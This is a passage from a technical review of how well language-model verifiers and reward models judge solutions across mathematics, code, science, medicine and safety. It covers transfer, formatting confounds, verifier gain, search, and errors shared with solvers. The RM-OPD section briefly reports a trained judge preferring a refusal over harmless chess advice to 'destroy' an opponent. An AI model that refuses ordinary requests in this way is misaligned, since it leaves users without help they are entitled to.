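The physics and code results are based on the 14-billion-parameter model. Roughly two thirds of that model's gain came from giving usable verdicts more often, compared with about a third for the 7-billion-parameter model.

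Even after the correction, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores only 10 and 12% when prompted, far below the 39.1 and 32.7% that Khalifa and colleagues report for random guessing. Its usable verdicts were probably almost all the same. For this model, learning to use both verdicts counts as a gain in judgement, though a very basic one.

Better formatting cannot explain QwQ's 22.5-point F1 gain on OlympiadBench, because the share of unusable outputs nearly doubled. Khalifa and colleagues found this model hard to train with LoRA and expect that full training would fix its remaining format problems.

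The correction is approximate and probably overstates how well the prompted judges would have done had they always finished, because models are more likely to loop on hard solutions, where they would also have made more mistakes. It is also unclear which F1 formula was used, since coin flips on whole solutions would score 50% on ProcessBench's own F1, well above the reported figures for random guessing.

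### A better prompt recovers much of the gain

The prompted scores above come from asking the models for a single yes or no. Both larger models did better when asked to name the first bad step. Against this stronger baseline, the 14-billion-parameter model's gain from training falls from 14.5 to 9.6 points on OlympiadBench and from 17.9 to 9.1 on OmniMath. QwQ's gain falls from 22.5 to 7.7 on OlympiadBench and from 17.7 to 4.2 on OmniMath. Changing the instruction therefore accounts for about a third to three quarters of the apparent gain from training.

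The better prompt still left 17 to 18% of outputs unusable. With the correction, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model would score about 93% on both parts, compared with 89% and 88% for the trained one. The 93% is probably inflated, for the reason just given. Even so, training may only have made this model finish its outputs, without improving its judgement even in mathematics.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates format from reasoning more directly, though it studies solvers rather than verifiers. It trained a model by reinforcement learning in four ways and classified the model's wrong answers on MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% of cases to at most 0.8%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so nearly all of the gain was in reasoning. Classifying ThinkPRM's mistakes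 the same way, before and after training, would replace the rough correction with a direct count.

### Training on formal logic and proofs

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the base models without verification training in new subjects. Its method, FoVer, takes step labels from software that checks formal arguments.

Suppose a solver is given that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. Its first step derives B from A and the first rule. Its second step derives C from B, but cites the first rule again instead of the second. The software tests whether each step's cited premises could be true while its conclusion is false. The first step is correct because B must be true if A and the first rule are. The second is wrong because nothing in its cited premises connects B to C, even though C follows from the full set of facts.

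Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps this way, half from logic puzzles and half from formal proofs about grade-school word problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. These verifiers don't write out a check, so the experiments don't test whether written checking transfers. But they avoid ThinkPRM's main confound, because a model that only scores a label cannot loop or run out of space.

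After training, Llama scored a correct ProcessBench step higher than an incorrect one 77.3% of the time, up from 67.4%, and Qwen did so 85.8% of the time, up from 75.9%. Chance is 50%. This measure uses no threshold, so a model cannot improve on it just by becoming more or less lenient overall. Learning from formal proofs therefore improved the models' judgement of ordinary mathematical prose. Training helped much less with choosing answers, adding an average of 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen across four mathematics benchmarks.

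The tests further from the training data are more relevant to transfer. Two cover natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three are puzzles about finding a free time slot, tracking swapped objects and sorting words alphabetically. The last is a version of MMLU-Pro without mathematics. The verifiers chose among seven solutions, and the table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. It also includes a verifier that another team trained from Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics alone.

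| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, mathematics | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ANLI) | 26.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Inference (HANS) | 69.2 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Time slots | 90.4 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Swapped objects | 90.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
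| Average | 62.4 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The Llama verifier gained 5.3 points on average, and four of its improvements were statistically significant. Qwen gained 0.9 points, with no significant change on any test. Training on mathematics alone improved Llama by 2.7 points, so the directly measured transfer from mathematics was modest.

Llama's significant gains all came on tasks where the question supplies the facts. In one time-slot puzzle, a witness saw Sarah at work from 11am to 2pm, but the solver concluded that she could have visited an art show during those hours. The untrained model scored that step 0.94, and the trained one scored it 0.06. Rejecting the step takes no outside knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, where many questions require outside knowledge, neither kind of training significantly changed Llama's result. With 250 questions per test, an effect of a few points could easily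 have gone unnoticed.

Training may also add less when the base model is stronger. On five benchmarks, FoVer raised Llama's average from 75.3% to 80.8%, but raised the average for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, only from 86.5% to 87.2%. A high starting score also leaves less room for improvement, so this is weak evidence that better models can already verify steps without this training.

A verifier can carry over a strict standard from its training along with the skill. When a solver rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, the FoVer verifier lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding was harmless. Formal proofs do not allow such shortcuts, but they are common in ordinary reasoning. Verifiers trained to compare final answers can also be too strict. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), specialised verifiers that match a solver's answer to a reference reached agreement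 rates below 90% on 168 test cases, mainly because they rejected too many equivalent answers. A prompted Qwen3-4B reached 92.3%. The verifiers had different base models, so the comparison does not prove that training made them worse, but it shows that a specialised verifier is not always better than a prompted general model.

### When subjects interfere

Training on one subject can also make a model a worse judge of another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this with generative preference models, which compare two whole responses and do not check individual steps. They trained the base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by reinforcement learning on more and more subjects. The figures are average accuracies on four benchmarks per subject.

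| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| Mathematics | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |

Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by 5.6 points and lowered it on safety by 3.7. Some of the gain on code may come from better formatting, since the training penalised badly formatted verdicts and the same base model often failed to give usable ones in Khalifa and colleagues' test. But better formatting should have helped on safety too, so the decline suggests the model became worse at judging safety. Mahan and colleagues' results also suggest this kind of loss, since the model they trained on mathematics, code and logic scored slightly below its untrained base on chat and safety.

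Su and colleagues explain interference through the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights increases its error fastest. Let *g*ₑ be the gradient for subject *e*, λₑ the weight of that subject in training, and η the size of a training step. One step changes the error on subject *e* by approximately

Δ*L*ₑ ≈ −η [λₑ‖*g*ₑ‖² + Σ λ_d⟨*g*ₑ, *g*_d⟩], summed over the other subjects *d*.

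The first term is the improvement from training on the subject itself. The second depends on how well the other subjects' gradients align with that subject's gradient. When the training data contain only mathematics, λ for safety is zero, so the first term disappears. Judgement of safety then improves if the mathematics and safety gradients point in broadly similar directions and worsens if they point in opposite directions.

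Such a conflict could arise because what counts as a good response differs by subject. In mathematics, the better response is usually the one with the right answer. In safety, a judge must consider what the user wants and whether a refusal is appropriate. In one test prompt, the user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent in chess. A judge trained on all three subjects together preferred a refusal over sound chess advice, and practice in checking derivations would not teach it to recognise that this request is harmless.

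The size of the interference is uncertain. Su and colleagues also trained a mathematics specialist, apparently with the same data and algorithm as the mathematics-only model in the table. The specialist scored 86.91% in mathematics, and the model in the table scored 83.87%. If such similar runs can differ by 3 points, the 3.7-point drop in safety could be partly chance, and so could the 3-point drop in mathematics after they added safety data.

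Their remedy is to train a separate specialist for each subject and combine the specialists in one model, the student. The student writes its own judgements, and the specialist for the relevant subject assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one. The combined model scored 86.02% in mathematics, 73.85% in code and 78.60% in safety, better than joint training in all three.

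Outside the training subjects, the results were mixed. On general chat, the combined model scored 60.98%, against 59.43% for the untrained base and 58.14% for joint training. It beat joint training by 5.3 points on one creative writing test and trailed it by 2.8 on another. Combining specialists limits how much training on one subject harms performance on the other training subjects, but there is little sign that it creates a general ability to judge. Su and colleagues leave step verifiers to future work.

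Training a step verifier on one subject can also interfere with its performance on another. When Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama on logic alone, it scored 46.0% on a logic benchmark, compared with 41.2% after training on both logic and proofs. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 90.4% after training on proofs alone and 88.4% after training on both. But the combined data gave the best results on all three unfamiliar tasks. Developers may therefore do better to train only on examples from the target subject if they have them, but a mixture seems preferable if they don't.

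### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

A critic writes comments that a solver can use to revise its work, so its training rewards more than a correct verdict. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic on programming tasks alone and tested it on JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The critic chose the better of two responses 64.3% of the time, close to the rate of much stronger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A critic trained on code can therefore be useful in other subjects. Measuring how much the training contributed would require comparing the critic's score with the untrained model's in each subject other than code.

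The 4-billion-parameter step verifier in *GPRM* (2026) averaged 64% on a collection of tests that includes MMLU-Pro, graduate-level science, code and instruction following, slightly ahead of a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This is impressive for a model of its size, but the two models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification training.

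*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) has a more suitable design. It trains small critics to guide coding agents (models that repair software over many steps) and tests untrained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in the same role. It also tests whether the critics transfer to other programming languages. Programming languages differ from each other much less than code differs from medicine, but the same design would work for both kinds of transfer.

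A further control would train the base model on mathematics problems with no verification task, to separate the effect of verification training from that of training in general. The tool-using model in *To Mix or To Merge* was good at judging reasoning even though its training included no verification task. If the control improves legal verification as much as training on mathematical verification does, the improvement is in general reasoning rather than in checking.

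The most important missing result is how well the untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B verifies physics and code solutions. Khalifa and colleagues could get this result with little extra work, because they already have the solutions. Running the untrained model on them, with the prompt for finding the first bad step, would show how much of ThinkPRM's performance in those subjects came from its training. Reporting the unusable outputs for both versions would show how much of any improvement came from better judgement rather than from fewer unusable outputs.

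## How far a verifier depends on knowing the subject

Language models that answer more questions correctly in a subject usually also verify solutions in it more accurately. Verification improves answers most in mathematics and logic, and less on questions that depend on remembered facts. But a verifier that knows little medicine can still catch some medical errors, and how many it catches depends on the kinds of mistakes the solver makes.

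### Checking logic, checking facts and solving again

A written check can test whether a step follows from earlier steps, test whether a stated fact is true, or solve the problem again and compare the answers. Suppose a medical exam asks how to treat a patient who is bleeding after too much heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An invented solution runs:

1. Heparin works by blocking the body's use of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors.
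2. A large dose of vitamin K overcomes this kind of block.
3. The patient should therefore receive vitamin K.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a verifier that tests only the logic will accept the solution. But the first step is false because it describes warfarin, a different drug. Heparin works by strengthening a protein called antithrombin, and its antidote is protamine. A verifier that checks facts will find the error only if it knows how heparin works. One that solves the problem again may answer "protamine" and reject the solution without identifying the wrong step. If the verifier also confuses the two drugs, both methods will confirm the mistake.

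Now suppose the solution describes antithrombin correctly but still recommends vitamin K. Nothing in it supports that conclusion, so a careful reader with no medical training could object.

A single verification chain can mix all three kinds of check, and researchers cannot tell from the verdict which kind determined it. They mostly have to infer this from where verifiers succeed and fail.

### Verifier gain

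*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The verifiers were models prompted to write out their reasoning before labelling a solution "correct" or "incorrect". The study measured a verifier's usefulness by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier.

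Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*.

The gain is positive whenever *t* is larger than *f*. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The table shows three invented cases. The gain is in percentage points and the other values are percentages.

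| Solver accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verifier accuracy | Accepted solutions that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 75 | +25 |
| 50 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 56 | +6 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 | 84 | 92 | +2 |

The verifier distinguishes right from wrong equally well in the last two rows. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 84% only because the better solver makes fewer mistakes for it to miss. The gain from using the verifier falls from 6 points to 2. High verifier accuracy on an easy subject is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is useful there.

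Verifier gain describes a system that keeps generating solutions until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the verifier gain formula predicted the actual improvement better with up to ten attempts than with up to three. Like best-of-*N*, the measure is based only on final answers, so it cannot show whether the verifier found the faulty step.

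### Why mathematics and logic benefit more

The nine benchmarks differ in how much knowledge they require. Three are generated puzzles: Sudoku, four-by-four matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Two cover school and competition mathematics. The other four are GPQA, the commonsense test CSQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

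Verifier gains were consistently higher for Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks than for GPQA, CSQA and both parts of MMLU. Lu and colleagues plot these results without listing the gain for each benchmark, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

They explain the difference by comparing how hard it is to check an answer with how hard it is to find one. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than filling it in. On GPQA or CSQA, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it, so a verifier that could not have answered the question has little basis for judging the answer.

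Matrix multiplication was in the low-gain group, although it needs no facts beyond the rule for multiplying. The usual way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again, which is as much work as the original problem. Gains can therefore be low because checking is no easier than solving, even when the verifier has the subject knowledge it needs.

Zeng and colleagues' mathematics-trained verifiers helped in physics but hardly at all in law. This may be partly because a verifier can recalculate an equation but has no comparable way to check a legal rule it has not learned.

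### Do better solvers make better verifiers?

Lu and colleagues compared 21 models as both solvers and verifiers. Models that solved more problems also verified more accurately. Every verifier judged solutions from the same set of solvers, so the comparison largely avoids the distortion in the table above. Verifier gain also rose with solving ability, but mainly for solutions by models from other families.

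*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this relationship more closely, using 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 MMLU-Pro questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems, including GPQA Diamond. The study measured a problem's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it in 64 attempts each. Where possible, each verifier judged four correct and four wrong solutions per solver for each problem, so that it could not score well by accepting everything.

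On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own solving ability. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship as limited by a threshold. Using a stronger verifier is therefore not always worthwhile. When a strong solver worked on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o helped no more than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

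Verifiers rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong ones followed no clear trend. A verifier that solves the problem itself would behave this way. It accepts a correct solution only when its own answer is also correct, which happens less often on hard problems. But it can reject a wrong solution even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two answers differ. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a verifier might also reject correct solutions to hard problems because it cannot follow them.

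Another result suggests that verifiers do not fully use their knowledge. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, in both multiple-choice reasoning and programming. This is surprising for questions with a single right answer, because a model could answer the question itself and accept the proposed solution only if the answers match. Its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was right, so it would be at least as accurate at verifying as at solving.

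A model that does worse than this must lose accuracy by reading the proposed solution, perhaps because a plausible argument leads it away from an answer it would have reached alone. If so, a heparin expert may judge a solution better by answering the question before reading it. Developers could easily test this by making a verifier commit to an answer before it sees the solution. The method would use about as much computing time as solving the problem, and it would not show which step is wrong.

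### What happens when the verifier has the right answer

Comparing different models cannot fully separate knowledge from other abilities, since a model that knows more medicine usually also reasons better. A better test compares how well one model judges solutions to questions it can and cannot answer itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that a judge's performance changes significantly between these two cases. This comparison doesn't fully isolate knowledge either, because the questions a judge cannot answer may also have solutions that are longer or harder to follow.

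A cleaner test keeps the model and the questions the same and supplies the missing knowledge, most simply by including the right answer in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues included the answer when they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the training solutions for VersaPRM. The prompt also defined good, acceptable and bad steps.

To test the labels, the team read three solutions to each of 30 questions, one that Llama had labelled correct and two that it had labelled wrong. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "wrong" ones. They then removed the right answer and the definitions from the prompt and had Llama judge the solutions again. Agreement fell to 7% on the solutions originally labelled correct and to 62% on the others.

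The labeller's agreement with people fell from 83% (25 of 30 solutions) to 7% (2 of 30). Missing knowledge alone does not easily explain such a low result, because a labeller that knew nothing and guessed would agree about half the time. If the team's judgements stayed the same, Llama must have given the wrong verdict on at least 23 of the 25 solutions that the team considered correct. Two things also changed at once, so the fall is weaker evidence than it seems that the labeller depended on knowing the answer.

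That pattern suggests the labeller had become far too strict. Without the definitions, Llama may have marked every vague or unnecessary step as an error. Having the right answer may also have led it to mark fewer errors, because a solution that reaches that answer probably has no serious mistake. Zeng and colleagues could separate the two effects by removing only the answer in one test and only the definitions in another.

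A model that is given the correct answer can judge a solution's conclusion without knowing the subject, but the answer doesn't supply the facts needed to check each step. For example, a labeller with no medical knowledge can tell that the heparin solution contains an error if it is told that the answer is protamine, but it may still place the error in the second step instead of the first.

### Looking up the facts

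A verifier can also search for the facts it lacks. This suits real use better, because nobody has the right answer in advance. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with judges that could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing the better of two long responses. These judges do not check individual steps.

Hu and colleagues created each pair by having a language model answer the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once without it. They counted the answer written with the document as better. The table shows how often general models without special training chose that answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

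| Judge | Wikipedia, no search | Wikipedia, search | Science, no search | Science, search | Medicine, no search | Medicine, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 44.0 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 | 72.5 | 46.6 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 34.0 |

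Searching helped every judge in every subject. It helped the first three judges more in science and medicine than on Wikipedia questions, as one would expect if the models already knew much of Wikipedia's content. On average, GPT-4o improved from 54.1% to 62.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by less than 2 points, so access to documents is evidently not enough if the model does not use them well.

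Three of the judges scored well below 50% in medicine without search, so they tended to prefer the answer written without the document. Those answers may have sounded more complete or more confident. The labels may also have lowered the scores, since they are based on how each answer was produced and not on whether an expert found it more accurate.

Hu and colleagues then trained a judge from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for choosing suitable searches. It reached 91.3%, while a judge of the same size, trained on the same 27,000 pairs without search, reached 68.0%. Search may not explain the whole gap, because the judge without search had already gone through different training. The training and test pairs also came from the same procedure, so the judge with search may partly have learned to recognise text based on a document. On two benchmarks from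 other teams, the judge with search averaged 78.5%, hardly better than the 78.1% of a judge that does not search.

The reward for searching was necessary. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge largely stopped searching and did worse. It searched far too much when they rewarded searches even if the verdict was wrong.

Search would mainly help a step verifier check facts. The verifier could find a page on how heparin works and reject the first step of the example. Search would help less with a solution that states every fact correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. A verifier may also never start a search if it flags nothing in the solution as uncertain.

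### Questioning the solver

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests what happens when verifiers face questions that may be too hard for them. A solver chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim and ask for a better justification. The exchange usually lasts at most twelve rounds.

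The system treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the solver never changed it. The team compared the accuracy of these answers with that of all the others, using questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. A large gap means that the verifier's decision carries useful information.

| Test | Solver | Verifier | Accepted unchanged, % correct | All others, % correct | Gap in points |
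|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2 | 52.2 | +32.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6 | 62.8 | +34.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 97.3 | 90.7 | +6.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 22.3 | −7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4 | 37.1 | +4.3 |
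| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 31.0 | +27.9 |

The two rows for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are the most informative, because only the questions differ between them. The answers Haiku accepted were more accurate than the rest on GPQA Diamond but less accurate on Humanity's Last Exam. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted claims it could not judge at all. The standard prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the verifier to accept reasoning that is "logically sound and internally consistent", which the heparin solution is.

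The reversal is less certain than the loss of the earlier gap. If this pair answered the same 513 questions as the strongest pair, the fall from +32 points is far too large to be chance, but −7.1 is only about two standard errors from zero. The questions were also hard for Sonnet, not just Haiku. Sonnet answered only 20.1% correctly, so the quality of the arguments probably fell too. To isolate the effect of the verifier's knowledge, the team would need to test a more knowledgeable verifier on Sonnet's answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

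One solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested on GPQA Diamond with two verifiers. Replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro increased the gap from 6.6 to 17.3 points, but the second system could also make up to six attempts at each question instead of one, so the better verifier may not account for the whole increase.

The gap is a poor measure of the verifier when the solver rarely makes mistakes, so the small gap for Gemini and Flash-Lite does not mean that Flash-Lite knew too little. Gemini answered 94.4% of the 198 questions correctly, which leaves only 11 errors, and Flash-Lite did not accept 8 of them. Even if it had accepted none of the 11 while accepting the same number of answers overall, the gap would have been about 13 points.

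Gemini's result also limits what older experiments on GPQA can show about current models. Lu and colleagues tested verifiers with at most 72 billion parameters, many of which probably could not answer most GPQA questions. A model that answers over 90% of the questions correctly has far fewer gaps in its knowledge to make up for.

The limit can reappear on harder questions. With GPT-5.5 as solver and Gemini as verifier, the gap on Humanity's Last Exam was 49.1 points in mathematics and 36.3 in computer science, but only 17.1 in biology and medicine. The difference between mathematics and biology is about 2.5 standard errors and fits the pattern that Lu and colleagues found in much smaller models. Physics fits less well, with a gap of 14.6 points, though it had only 37 questions.

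### Errors that need no expertise

A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still spot some mistakes, such as a wrong sum, a contradiction, or an answer to a different question from the one asked. Kamoi and colleagues' verifiers improved on puzzles that supply all the necessary facts, and Pisano and Navigli's planning data improved error detection in medicine without adding any medical knowledge.

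Even in subjects full of facts, many mistakes may not come from wrong knowledge. Wrong knowledge accounted for only about a sixth of the errors in DeltaBench's science solutions. But recognising the other errors sometimes takes expertise too, so a verifier that doesn't know the subject might miss some of them.

The formula for verifier gain shows how much the gain depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a solver is right half the time, and a verifier without subject knowledge accepts 90% of correct solutions, rejects every wrong solution with a visible slip, and accepts all other wrong solutions. The gain is 32 points if 80% of wrong solutions contain a visible slip, 14 points if half do, and 3 points if only 20% do.

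Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a small verifier can be useful in chemistry because answers there often depend on long derivations, in which it can notice a wrong sign or ratio, whereas recognizing errors in physics takes more knowledge. With GPT-5.4 as solver and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the gap on GPQA Diamond was 46.2 points in chemistry but 9.9 in physics.

Their numbers support a simpler explanation. GPT-5.4 answered about 95% of the physics questions correctly and about 61% of the chemistry questions, so the verifier had far fewer errors to find in physics. In chemistry, the verifier accepted only 16% of the answers, or about 15. All of them were right, but with so few accepted, it may just have recognised the easiest questions. Sorting the errors by type would show whether the verifier caught slips in the derivations, as the team believes.

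Better evidence comes from questions on which the solver was consistently wrong. Sedoc and colleagues sampled eight answers from Sonnet 4.6 to each GPQA Diamond question. All eight agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of these unanimous answers were wrong. The procedure with the smaller Haiku 4.5 did not accept 8 of the 12 wrong answers and 27 of the 130 right ones. Accuracy was 91.5% across all the unanimous answers and 96.3% among those the procedure accepted. A less capable verifier can therefore catch some mistakes that the solver repeats every time, although the study doesn't separate false facts from bad reasoning.

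Verifiers may be less able to compensate for missing knowledge as solvers improve. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to detect. A verifier closed 75.5% of the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B because the smaller model's mistakes, though more numerous, were easier to filter out.

Zhou and colleagues do not say which kinds of error disappear as solvers get stronger. These probably include arithmetic slips and contradictions, which a careful solver can correct without learning anything new. If so, more of a strong solver's remaining errors would resemble the heparin example, where the reasoning is sound but a premise is false. Sorting errors by type for solvers of increasing strength would show whether this happens, and whether verifiers for medicine and law will need more knowledge of the subject or better checking.

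## Errors that verifier and solver share

Checking a solution many times removes a verifier's random mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently. Verifiers are especially likely to accept wrong solutions written by the same model or a similar one. Models from different companies also often give the same wrong answer.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong step 30% of the time because it sometimes skips the arithmetic. A majority vote over 15 independent checks accepts the step only about 5% of the time. But if the step rests on a false premise that both the solver and the verifier treat as true, such as the claim that heparin blocks vitamin K, each check might accept it 80% of the time. The majority vote then accepts it over 99% of the time, which nearly eliminates the 20% chance that a single check would catch the error.

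Real collections of solutions contain both wrong steps that a verifier may carelessly accept and wrong steps that rest on a false belief it shares with the solver. If 90% of the wrong steps are of the first kind and 10% are of the second, a single check accepts 35% of all wrong steps and a majority vote of 15 checks accepts 14%. Adding more checks to the vote would bring that figure closer to 10% but never below it.

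### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and voting may reduce only one of these errors. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, measured the two errors separately on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent mathematics competition problems. Their two verifiers were a prompted Qwen3-8B and FARE-20B, which another team had trained to evaluate solutions.

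| Verifier | Checks per solution | Flawed solutions with the first error found (%) | Flawless solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 18.0 | 78.6 |
| | 4 | 18.7 | 88.9 |
| | 8 | 18.8 | 92.1 |
| FARE-20B | 1 | 28.5 | 76.2 |
| | 4 | 27.4 | 85.7 |
| | 8 | 28.3 | 87.3 |

Voting over eight checks reduced Qwen's false rejections from 21.4% to 7.9% but hardly helped it find errors. This suggests that false rejections are mostly random and missed errors mostly systematic, but the voting rule may exaggerate the contrast. Each check names the first wrong step or reports no error. If three checks report no error and five reject the solution at five different steps, "no error" wins the vote. Voting first on whether to accept the solution, and then on the location of the error, would show how much the rule contributes to the contrast.

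On the easier ProcessBench problems, four checks raised the average share of errors that Qwen3-8B found from 60.6% to 64.3%, so some of its misses there were random.

A verifier can systematically miss errors that it is able to detect. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's internal states just before it accepted a wrong step and just before it rejected one. They then added the average difference to the model's state at each paragraph break, a technique called steering. In one example, the solver had simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. The unaltered verifier accepted this, while the steered one calculated the correct *x* + 59. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, steering reduced false acceptances by up to a third, so the model could have found many of the errors it missed. Steering the verifier on every solution also increased false rejections.

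The team derived the steering direction only from flawed solutions that the model accepted in some of 16 checks and judged correctly in the others. The method may therefore do little to correct a false belief that the model holds in every check.

Unfamiliar material can cause both kinds of error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs, three times each. The table shows the average number of mistakes per trial.

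| Method | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Sun's step-by-step agent | 3 | 0 |

The first three methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof. Sun thinks rigorous-sounding false claims about unfamiliar mathematics misled them. Sun's agent, which must expand every step and support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source, rejected all ten invalid proofs. But it also rejected a valid proof because it lacked the background knowledge that specialists in that field take a certain property of groups for granted. The test included few proofs, and the agent rejected only one more invalid proof than sentence-by-sentence checking did. Both methods classified the same number of proofs correctly overall.

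How plausible a mistake looks also affects whether a verifier accepts it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted wrong final answers in mathematical solutions. For one type of planted error, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the answers within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those more than twice the correct value.

All three studies are about mathematics. They don't show whether false acceptances would outnumber false rejections in law or medicine, or which kind of error voting would reduce more.

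### Solutions by the same model or family

Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own work and generally largest across families.

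To measure similarity, they used a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of models, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two solutions to each problem, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and averaged it over all problems. They compared 24 pairs within model families and 108 across families. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Across families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose, while within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

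Such a measure may reflect wording and layout as well as reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each verifier assigned to the solver's text, after adjusting for text that is predictable for every model. False acceptance again rose with similarity, both within families (slope 0.24) and across them (0.46). Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across families (−0.18) and was nearly flat within them (0.04).

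Reasoning training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. After this training, both families accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking their own work, but they became better at checking solutions from other model families.

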